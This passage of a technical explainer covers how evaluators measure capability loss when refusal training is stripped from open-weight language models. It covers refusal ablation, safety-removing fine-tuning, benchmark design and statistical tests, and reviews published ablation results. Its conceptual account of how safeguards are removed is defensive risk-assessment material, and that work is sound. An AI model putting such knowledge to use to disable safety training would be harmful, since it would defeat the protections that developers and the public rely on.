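# Measuring capability loss after safety training is removed from a language model

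## What is modified, what may be lost, and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then on examples and feedback that teach it to follow instructions. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests that break the developer's safety policy, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

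Refusal training changes a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. Some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People undo refusal training in two general ways. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further until it answers requests it used to decline, or they edit the weights directly, without more training. One such edit, refusal ablation, cancels the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. A safety-removing modification is fine-tuning or weight editing after which a model no longer refuses requests it was trained to refuse. The original model is the one the developer released, with its refusal training intact, and the modified model is the same model after the change.

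The weights that produce refusals also produce arithmetic, grammar and chemistry, so a change aimed at refusals can affect those abilities too. Collateral capability loss is a decline in abilities that the modification was not meant to change. If the original model solves 80 of 100 arithmetic problems and the modified model solves 72, the loss on that test is 8 percentage points. Researchers have a similar worry about unlearning, in which they deliberately make a model lose chosen knowledge. *ICCU* (2026), an unlearning study, uses a general-knowledge test to detect what it calls "collateral damage".

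### Ability and willingness

Fewer refusals are the purpose of the modification, so they do not count as a loss. However, a low test score can reflect refusal rather than inability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied gpt-oss, an open-weight model that their employer, OpenAI, was preparing to release. The release candidate scored 0.0 on one free-response biology test because it declined to answer, so the score does not show what the model could have written. When the team trained the model to comply and to do better at biology, its scores rose on many biology tests. They attribute the rise partly to the end of the refusals and partly to new ability.

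Refusal scores need the same care. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of models with whole layers removed, counts a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain any of 27 set phrases. It averages the refusal rate on 100 unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on 100 harmless ones. A model that refuses nothing scores 50%, as does one that refuses everything. A successful safety-removing modification would therefore lower the score to 50%, so a fall to that level is not evidence of damage.

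A modified model's tone may also change. It may drop its warnings, write at greater length or hedge less, but none of this is a loss of ability unless the answers also become less correct or less useful. Reduced hedging is harder to classify, because a model that stops expressing doubt may also make more false claims. Researchers can separate disposition from ability by measuring both. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares training methods by the misaligned behaviour of the resulting models, and also tests every model on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks to check that lost ability does not explain the differences. Most of the benchmark scores stayed within a narrow range.

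*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) scores publicly available fine-tuned models separately on safety, cybersecurity, excessive refusal (declining harmless requests) and general capability. On general capability, the fine-tuned versions scored 9.5 points below their starting models in the Llama family and 9.2 points below in the Qwen family. On excessive refusal, the Llama versions did slightly better than their starting models, while the Qwen versions did worse by 20.1 points on average. A single combined score would have mixed lost ability with changes in how readily the models answer. People made these versions for many purposes, including coding, so the figures do not isolate the effect of removing refusals.

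### Why the measurement matters

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated a model's potential for harm by reporting its refusal rate on unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues point out that this rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. To learn what a release could enable, evaluators have to remove the refusals and test the capabilities that remain.

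Evaluators cannot observe the original model's ability on hazardous questions while it declines to answer, so they test the modified model instead. Suppose the original could answer 70% of a set of such questions correctly, but the modification does enough damage that the modified model answers only 60% correctly. Evaluators who miss the damage will record 60% as the original's ability. Someone else who removes the refusals with less damage will end up with a more capable model than the risk assessment allowed for.

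The opposite mistake is to assume that the modification caused no loss, credit the modified model with the original's 70%, and so overstate what that copy can do by ten points. This matters to anyone judging the threat from a modified model already in circulation, and to anyone who wants to use one for legitimate work.

Tests can support a claim of no capability loss only for the abilities they measure. Wallace and colleagues write that an adversary could disable refusals "without harming capabilities", citing scores that held up on benchmarks such as GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Those scores are good evidence about multiple-choice science, but they don't show whether the model's longer written answers held up too.

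Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests of deliberately altered versions. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and the field has no standard procedure for such tests. A mistaken estimate is also hard to correct after release. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million monthly downloads of the larger gpt-oss model, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using those copies.

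### Tests with an answer key

Most claims about capability loss rest on exact-answer benchmarks, which a program scores by matching a letter, a number or a short string to an answer key. Because nobody has to read the answers, these tests are cheap and easy to repeat.

The best-known test is MMLU. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%, and the team estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. Researchers still treat MMLU as a standard test. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation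 Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses MMLU results for 4,272 models, with each answer recorded only as right or wrong.

Evaluators extract the answer letter in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues end each prompt with "Answer:" and take the most probable of the four letters. Others let the model write a reply and look for a letter in it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines accuracy on MMLU as an exact match with the correct choice. The difference matters for a model that may refuse. Comparing probabilities yields a letter even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal, and Dombrowski and colleagues use this method to keep willingness to answer from affecting the ability score. Scoring only written replies would count the refusal as wrong and make the original model look less able than it is.

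GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics word problems, which people wrote for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, including herself. Half of the people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The solver must find how many sodas are left. The party drinks 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 sodas, so the answer is 14.

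The published solution adds a stray 3 and gets 11, so a scorer using that key would mark the correct answer wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them. The scorer checks only the final number, and they note that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the usual exact-answer benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, commissioned four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and had at least two experts from different organisations check each one. Their paper describes 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* uses a version with 3,668. The questions approximate dangerous knowledge, and the team removed sensitive material before publication. WMDP does not aim to test general biology, such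 as the paper's example that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, but a question offering mitochondria and three other cell parts as options would have the same form as a WMDP item. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

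### Tests that need a judge

In an open-ended test, the model writes a free answer that someone must judge. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because free text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric.

TruthfulQA exists in both forms. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories, to which many people would give a popular but false answer. When asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the largest model in the paper's example replied with seven years of bad luck; a truthful reply is that the mirror breaks. In the main version, the model writes a sentence and people judge it. In the multiple-choice version, a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to stored true and false answers. A "TruthfulQA score" can therefore refer to either kind of test unless the version is specified.

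Lin and colleagues count any answer as truthful if it avoids a false statement, so "No comment" passes. Their best model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so 37% of its answers were truthful but told the user little. A modification that makes a model more willing to give a definite answer could therefore lower its truthfulness score without erasing any knowledge. The informativeness score helps distinguish this change from a loss of knowledge.

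Other open-ended tests have no short correct answer. MT-Bench, for example, consists of conversations over several turns. In the version that *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes, an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, rates each reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence, and the final score is the average. A scorer with an answer key can grade the soda problem by checking one number. But if the task is to explain the calculation to a child who got it wrong, the judge has to consider whether the steps are sound, whether the explanation addresses the child's mistake and whether a child could follow it, so two judges may reasonably disagree.

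### The before-and-after comparison

In every test, the evaluator gives the original and modified models the same prompts and uses the same decoding settings, so the modification is the only difference between the two runs. Decoding settings are the rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the comparison involves no random sampling. The capability loss is the original model's score minus the modified model's score, and a negative result means the modified model did better.

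The original and modified models need identical prompts, because a change in prompt can shift scores even when the weights stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with up to five worked examples before each question, and it scored 43.9%. Without the examples, the same model scored about 37.7%. If an evaluator gave the examples only to the original model, that gap of roughly 6 points would look like serious damage to the modified one.

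*What Breaks and What Comes Back* applies these controls in a study of removing layers rather than refusals. It gives every version of a model the same fixed set of questions, using greedy decoding and the model family's own chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. Because the protocol is the same before and after the change, a quirk of the scoring may shift the absolute scores but is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the change.

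Rerunning the original model gives a better baseline than using its published scores. Wallace and colleagues worked from a near-final version of gpt-oss and warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, the document that OpenAI published with the release. Their biology experiment also removed refusals while training the model on biology and improving its use of a web browser. This suited their aim of finding the most an attacker could achieve, but it cannot show how much capability is lost by removing refusals alone, because gains from the extra training could mask a loss.

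A third model can help explain a loss in capability. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) uses greedy decoding to test the original model, a version after refusal ablation and a version with a comparable edit in a random direction on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions. If both edited versions lose the same amount of accuracy, the likely cause is the disturbance any such edit causes. A larger loss after refusal ablation would suggest that the signal behind refusals also supports something else the model needs.

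## Why a benchmark score can stay the same while answers get worse

There are five reasons why the modified model can give worse answers than the original but get nearly the same score on an exact-answer benchmark.

Much of the evidence comes from models that were compressed to make them cheaper to run, often by quantization, which stores numbers such as the weights less precisely. Compression and the removal of safety training are both supposed to leave a model's other abilities unchanged, so the same measurement problems arise and the same statistics apply. The size of the effects may differ, because quantization usually rounds most of the weights, whereas removing refusals targets one behaviour.

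### Only the top option counts

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 to a question's four options, and the first option is correct. After the modification, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. The first option still has the highest probability, so the evaluator records a correct answer both times. But if the model sampled its answer from those probabilities, it would be right 40% of the time instead of 60%. Every question in a benchmark could shift this way without changing the score.

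The best option's lead over the second best has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.10. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call this lead the top margin in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found that a compressed model was more likely to change its answer where the original model's margin was small. A model with smaller margins is therefore easier to push into a wrong answer, even if its score has not yet fallen.

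Evaluators can measure the change directly if they have the probabilities. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision model, reports an "answer shift", which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the option probabilities. In the example it is 0.20. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score, so the score on this question would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. This works only when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

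Greedy decoding also discards information about the model's confidence. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. If the model samples its answers, it scores 67% on average. Under greedy decoding, it is right whenever that probability exceeds one half, which is true of three quarters of the questions, so it scores 75%. Greedy decoding keeps a before-and-after comparison simple, but the score doesn't change if the model becomes less confident and its top answers stay the same. Miller suggests keeping the model's normal sampling and averaging the scores of several answers to each question.

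### Choosing an answer and producing one

In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is one of the options. In one MMLU question, the model has to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. A model that no longer counts both ends of a list might still rule out 22 and 23, and a guess between the other two would be right half the time. Without the options, it would subtract 25 from 100, write 75 and be wrong every time.

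The options can also give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a version with up to ten options, where guessing scores about 10%. These figures measure how much an answerer could get from the options alone, not whether a model relies on such clues when it can also read the question. Without that training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

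Chandak and colleagues then compared the two formats on difficult problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose written answers a program can check. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the agreement between multiple-choice results and checked written answers was only 0.26. In 85% of the mismatches, the model got the multiple-choice version right and the written version wrong. If a modification weakens a model's ability to work out an answer but leaves it able to recognize one, its multiple-choice score may barely change.

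Guessing also makes the losses that do appear look smaller. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) assume that a model either has the knowledge to answer a question or guesses evenly among the options. On a four-option test, a model that can answer 60% of the questions without guessing would score 70% on average, because it would guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If that 60% fell to 50%, the score would fall to 62.5%, so a 10-point loss of knowledge would lower the score by only 7.5 points.

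### Small errors in long answers

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the answer, 61% of its 50-step answers will be free of errors (0.99^50). If its accuracy per step drops to 98%, only 36% will be. A test of single steps would show a loss of 1 point, while the share of error-free 50-step answers would fall by about 24 points. On eight-step problems, the longest in GSM8K, the share would fall from 92% to 85%.

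This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If the model corrected half of its errors, the effective reliabilities would be 99.5% and 99%, and the 50-step success rate would fall from 78% to 61%. Real errors also cluster on the hard steps, and a mistake in an essay may weaken one paragraph without ruining the rest. The example shows why a small loss can matter more in long answers, but we can't use it to predict how much worse a particular model's answers will be.

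Dutta and colleagues found a pattern consistent with errors compounding over longer answers. Under two forms of quantization, 12–30% of results changed on GSM8K, compared with 2–4% on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions. However, they attribute the gap to TriviaQA being easier for the models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The changes also include both gains and losses.

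### Losses and gains that cancel

Suppose the original and modified models take the same test of 1,000 questions. The modified model gets 60 wrong that the original got right, and 55 right that the original got wrong. Its score is only 0.5 points lower, but 115 results, or 11.5%, have changed. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. Across seven benchmarks, their quantized models scored within about 2 points of the originals, while as many as 13.6% of the results flipped.

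Gains can nearly match losses because models tend to have larger margins on the questions they get right, which makes those answers more stable. In one compressed version of the largest Llama 2 model, 5.0% of the correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Any change to a correct answer is a loss, while a changed incorrect answer on a four-option question has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming correct. If a model began with 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, those rates would produce 25 losses and 22 gains.

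*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports the same pattern in public records of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some results had still flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a 198-question MMLU subject, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. An exact tie is more likely by chance on such a short test. The records also cover only models that people chose to submit or publish.

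Whether flips that cancel out count as damage depends on what caused them. Harmon and colleagues argue that recalling one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count losses and gains separately. They also subtract the flips that guessing alone would produce. For a four-option test, the expected share of questions lost by chance is the original model's error rate times the modified model's error rate, divided by three. With scores of 70% and 69.5%, this is 0.30 × 0.305 / 3, or about 3%, which would explain about 30 of the 60 losses and 30 of the 55 gains. The correction assumes that the two models guess independently, but under greedy decoding, two versions of nearly the same model will often make the same guess, so the formula probably subtracts too much.

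Some flips occur even without any modification. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unaltered model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of the results changed. Changing the hardware or software raised the figure to as much as 2.8%, because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. An evaluator should rerun the original model to find this background rate before attributing flips to the modification.

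### Damage outside the test

A benchmark can measure a loss only on the kinds of question it contains, and a large loss in a small area barely changes the average. If a modification lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points in one MMLU subject with 200 questions, the model gets 60 more questions wrong out of almost 16,000, and its overall score falls by less than 0.4 points.

Harmon and colleagues found uneven losses of this sort when they compared models' performance in about a hundred subject areas before and after further training. Training to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, while the models improved at mathematics. An average over all the subjects would have combined these losses and gains.

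The benchmark may not test other abilities at all. Harmon and colleagues read the errors of models trained further for a specialty such as coding and found that the models followed instructions and formats less faithfully. A coding model might answer a question about a US president and then start writing computer code. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so an evaluator who always supplies five examples, as is common on MMLU, could miss it. Dutta and colleagues also found worse conversational answers from compressed models whose MMLU scores were within 1 point of the original's.

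Capability may also be lost in subjects the original model refuses to discuss, where it gives no written answers to compare. Comparing the probabilities the two models assign to multiple-choice options avoids the refusals but has the same limits as other multiple-choice tests.

### How small a loss a benchmark can detect

Even a real loss on the tested questions may be too small to distinguish from chance variation. A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For answers marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 70% on 1,000 questions, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points.

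If the original and modified models had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.45² + 1.45²), or 2.05 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 4 points here, so an observed loss of 3 points would be compatible with no true loss.

In practice both models answer the same questions, and a hard set lowers both scores together. A paired analysis accounts for this by using the difference on each question, which is 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no change. The variance of these values is the flip rate minus the square of the net loss. With 60 losses and 55 gains, the standard error is √((0.115 − 0.005²)/1,000), or 1.07 points. The 95% interval is now about 2.1 points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 2.6.

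Comparing two models question by question reduces the standard error most when they rarely disagree. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when both models are about 50% accurate, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, treating their scores as independent overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. An evaluator who combines the two published standard errors as if the scores were independent may therefore dismiss a real loss as noise.

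Related questions give a less precise score than the same number of unrelated ones, because they carry less information. MGSM, for instance, contains 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. When Miller treated all the questions as independent, the standard error of one model's score was 0.86 points. It rose to 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem. An evaluator who lengthens a test by rewording its prompts can likewise understate the standard error by treating the reworded prompts as independent.

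Evaluators can calculate in advance how many questions they need. In one of Miller's examples, which scores each question by the probability of the correct answer, about 969 questions would reveal a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For right-or-wrong scoring with 11.5% flips, the same formula gives about 9,000 questions to detect a loss of 1 point and 36,000 for half a point. In another of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points with one sampled answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

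### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the statistician of that name published in 1947, asks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. The evaluator first sorts the questions by the results of both models. If the original scored 70% in the running example, the table looks like this:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 640 | 60 |
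| Original model wrong | 55 | 245 |

The 885 questions on which the results agree do not help to decide which model is better, so the test uses only the 115 flips. If the modification had no overall effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. McNemar's original statistic is the squared difference between losses and gains divided by their sum, here (60 − 55)²/115, or 0.22. This is not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a value above 3.84.

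Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided version of the test, which suits a search for losses. It gives a probability of about 0.35 for at least 60 heads in 115 fair tosses, so a split this uneven is ordinary when there is no real loss. With 115 flips, the test would reach the 5% level only at 67 losses and 48 gains, a net loss of 1.9 points.

A non-significant result does not show that the models are equally good. Suppose an evaluator uses only 20 questions and finds three losses and one gain. The score has fallen by 10 points, but the p-value is 0.31 because four changed answers are too few to rule out chance. Treating "no significant difference" as proof of no loss would therefore reward small tests, which are more likely to miss a real loss.

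### Showing that a loss is small

To support a claim of no meaningful loss, evaluators need a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the largest loss they would consider unimportant. After testing both models, they calculate a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the loss by adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed loss. The modified model passes if this limit is below the margin. In the running example, the limit is 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.07, or 2.3 points, so the model would pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 2.

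The evaluator must fix the margin before seeing the results. Anyone who knows that the limit is 2.3 could guarantee a pass by choosing a margin of 2.5. The right margin depends on the use. Someone screening a hobby project might accept 3 points, while a risk assessor who treats the modified model's score as a measure of the original's ability may need a smaller margin.

Singh uses a related method, the equivalence test, which also requires that the modified model is not better by more than the margin. With a margin of 2 points, about 71% of the 1,707 comparisons were inconclusive, meaning that the equivalence test did not establish equivalence and McNemar's test did not detect a difference. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None had stated a margin in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible". The claims may still be true,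 but readers have no standard against which to check them.

The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate and the margin. Singh calculates that, at the flip rates typical of compressed models, MMLU needs 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for a margin of 1 point, since halving the margin quadruples the requirement. GPQA is harder, but its results flip less often, so it needs only 749 for a margin of 2 points. By Singh's formula, these counts give a one-sided non-inferiority test an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal. Singh attributes that 80% to an equivalence test, but an equivalence test has to succeed on both sides, and with the same counts it would do so only about 60% of the time.

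A pass applies only to the benchmark and scoring method the evaluator used. Thousands more multiple-choice questions would narrow the confidence interval but would not test whether the model can still answer without options or sustain a long explanation.

### What exact answers do well

Kübler and colleagues argue that accuracy is sensitive enough to detect damage. They object that Dutta and colleagues treated a difference of up to 2 points as negligible without calculating its uncertainty. In their own tests on 25,282 questions, one compressed model scored 0.79 points below the original (p < 0.0001) and had a flip rate of 9.0%. Another version of the same model had a similar flip rate, 8.7%, but no loss of accuracy, so a rule based on flips alone would not have distinguished the damaged model from the apparently undamaged one.

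They also report detecting a loss of about 0.3 points in a larger model, but the evidence is weaker. They combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three p-values was below 5%. For this model, the p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. In theory, this rule can produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower.

The first of these losses was clear on the larger benchmarks, including MATH, whose problems take several steps to solve. A mistake in an earlier step can make the final answer wrong, so a test scored against an answer key can still detect errors in multi-step work.

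An answer key can also help score free-form answers. In answer matching, the model answers the question without seeing the options, and a second model decides whether the reply means the same as the answer in the key. On MATH, Chandak and colleagues found that a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the program's verdicts at 0.97, while a far larger model that judged the answers without the key reached only 0.72. Removing the options makes the test harder to pass by recognition, but removing the key as well makes the scores less reliable. Answer matching needs questions specific enough to have one correct answer, which rules out most requests for advice or explanation.

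Exact-answer tests are cheap, easy to repeat, and unaffected by a judge's preference for longer or friendlier answers. But their scores depend on how the scoring program extracts each answer. When Singh rescored one unmodified model's GSM8K replies with a different rule for extracting the final number, its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a modification changes how a model lays out its answers, a strict extraction rule could make it look as if the model had lost much of its arithmetic ability when it hadn't. Evaluators can check for this by saving the replies and scoring them again under a second rule.

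## Experiments scored by exact answers

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), on which most later work on refusal ablation builds, reports exact-answer benchmark scores for several models before and after ablation. Most scores stayed within the margin of error, but TruthfulQA scores fell by about 1 to 3.5 percentage points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a 1-point fall in a single model could be chance. Falls in several models are less likely to be chance.

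The finding encouraged the view that removing refusals barely reduces a model's capabilities. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) still describes the damage to ordinary chat models as negligible. But even the 2024 results were uneven, and *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) points out that early Qwen models lost more capability than the others. Later experiments have found anything from no measurable change to a fall of almost 19 points on GSM8K.

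### Multiple-choice knowledge

Scores changed least in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, which tested six models on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions and used an edit in a random direction as the control for refusal ablation. The table gives each model's original score and how much each edit changed it.

| Model | Original MMLU score | Change after refusal ablation (pp) | Change after a random edit (pp) |
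|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

No score moved by more than 2.1 points, and the paper concludes that both edits left general capability intact. In five of the six models, the two edited versions scored within a point of each other. The exception, Qwen3-32B, lost 2.1 points after refusal ablation and none after the random edit, as would be expected if the signal behind refusals also supported some of the model's knowledge. But this happened in only one model, and the loss amounts to 21 questions. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 21 is significant only if fewer than 115 answers changed between correct and incorrect, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

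The same experiments also show that MMLU scores can barely change when a model's behaviour changes a lot. The researchers asked each model whether it had meant to give its previous answer. Before any edit, Qwen3-14B said yes 42 points more often about answers it had given freely than about answers elicited by an attack. After edits in random directions, that difference was −3 points on average, but the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points.

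Gemma-3-12B is a similar case. The researchers found no version of refusal ablation that kept side effects on this model within their limits. They believe the version they used removed "substantial benign behavioral signal alongside refusal". After ablation, the share of its own answers that the model said it had intended, when not under attack, fell from 37.5% to 17.8%, while its MMLU score rose by 0.1 points.

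The scoring rule may also introduce errors. Each model could write at most four tokens, and the program took the first A, B, C or D it found. Depending on how the program handles whole words, a reply beginning "Based on" could count as a B. Qwen3-14B scored almost 5 points below the smaller Qwen3-8B, an odd result that an extraction problem could explain. The program scored both edited versions by the same rule, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute scores, unless an edit changed how the model begins its replies.

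Chacón Menke and Tan found a clearer loss when they ran MMLU with five worked examples on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Scores barely changed for Llama 3.1 and a reasoning model built on Llama. Gemma 2 fell 1.1 points, and Qwen2.5 fell 3.6 points, from 74.2% to 70.6%. The standard error of a full MMLU score is about 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5's drop.

### Arithmetic and longer reasoning

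Larger losses appear on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number in several steps. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares each of three models with three versions modified by different forms of refusal ablation. The table gives the range of changes across the three versions of each model.

| Model | Original GSM8K score | Change on GSM8K (pp) | Change on MMLU (pp) |
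|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | −4.47 to −0.23 | −0.49 to −0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | −0.91 to −0.15 | −0.76 to −0.28 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | −18.81 to +1.51 | −1.56 to −0.03 |

The standard error of each GSM8K score is between 1.23 and 1.38 points, so seven of the nine changes, including the gain of 1.51, are too small to distinguish from chance. The 4.47-point fall is probably real, since it is a little over twice the standard error of the difference. The 18.81-point fall is far too large to be sampling noise. That version of Yi solved 52.1% of the problems, a score more than a quarter lower than the original's.

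The same version lost 1.56 points on MMLU. An evaluator who ran only MMLU could have detected a change but would have badly underestimated the capability loss. Even with the two standard errors combined as if the scores were independent, the upper confidence limit for the MMLU loss is about 2.5 points, so the modified model would pass a non-inferiority test on MMLU with a margin of 3 points, despite the collapse in its GSM8K score.

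Young suggests that the model's circuits for arithmetic may overlap with those for refusal. If the overlap were unavoidable, every effective edit should damage Yi's arithmetic, but the other two versions scored within about 1.5 points of the original. Those two edits may also have removed fewer refusals. Readers can't check this from the main results, which give the remaining refusal rate for only one of the three forms of edit. Young also made and tested each version only once, so a repeat of the most damaging edit might do more or less harm.

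The results for a fourth model show why the original model needs testing as well. Young had no baseline for Zephyr 7B, but two modified versions of it scored 33.4% and 33.2% on GSM8K. Young took this agreement as a sign that the model's abilities were stable, but the scores would be just as close if both versions had lost ten points from the original.

Qwen2.5 again did worst of Chacón Menke and Tan's four models, falling 9.2 points on a shortened GSM8K, from 83.7% to 74.5%. The Llama-based reasoning model fell 3.0 points, Llama 3.1 fell 0.2, and Gemma 2 gained 1.2. The shortened test uses about 100 selected questions to estimate a full score. With 100 questions marked right or wrong, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so Qwen2.5's fall on GSM8K is much less certain than its smaller fall on MMLU. But Qwen2.5 also lost 5.9 points on a shortened set of school science questions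 and 9.6 on a shortened TruthfulQA, and chance is unlikely to explain all these losses together.

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied refusal ablation to four reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and compared scores on three benchmarks. AIME 2025 has problems from an American mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and BBEH Mini has difficult reasoning puzzles. The edited models did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% in relative terms.

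Relative loss is the drop in score as a share of the original score. If a model's score falls from 60% to 51%, the drop is 9 percentage points and the relative loss is 15%. A fall from 20% to 17% is also a 15% relative loss, though the drop is only 3 points. The most damaged version of Yi had a relative loss of 26.5%, which is within the range for the reasoning models.

None of these twelve results is strong evidence on its own. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 9 points, and a 20% relative loss amounts to three problems. The consistency of the results is more persuasive. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, at least ten of the twelve would favour the original model only about 2% of the time. That figure is too low, because the twelve comparisons involve only four edited models, and a badly damaged model is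 likely to do worse on all three tests.

The researchers interpret the losses as a sign that refusals and general abilities are partly entangled in these models. But their capability tests compare only the original and edited models, with no randomly edited model as a control. The results are therefore equally compatible with a simpler explanation, that long reasoning is easily disturbed and almost any edit of this strength would have done the same harm.

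### When the scoring exaggerates a loss

*CRMA* (Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear case in which a change of format looked like a loss of arithmetic ability. The researchers work for a company developing a way to teach a model new subjects without making it forget old ones. They trained Gemma 2 9B on five subjects in turn and tested it before and after. The same measurement problem arises when safety training is removed, although they were not trying to remove refusals.

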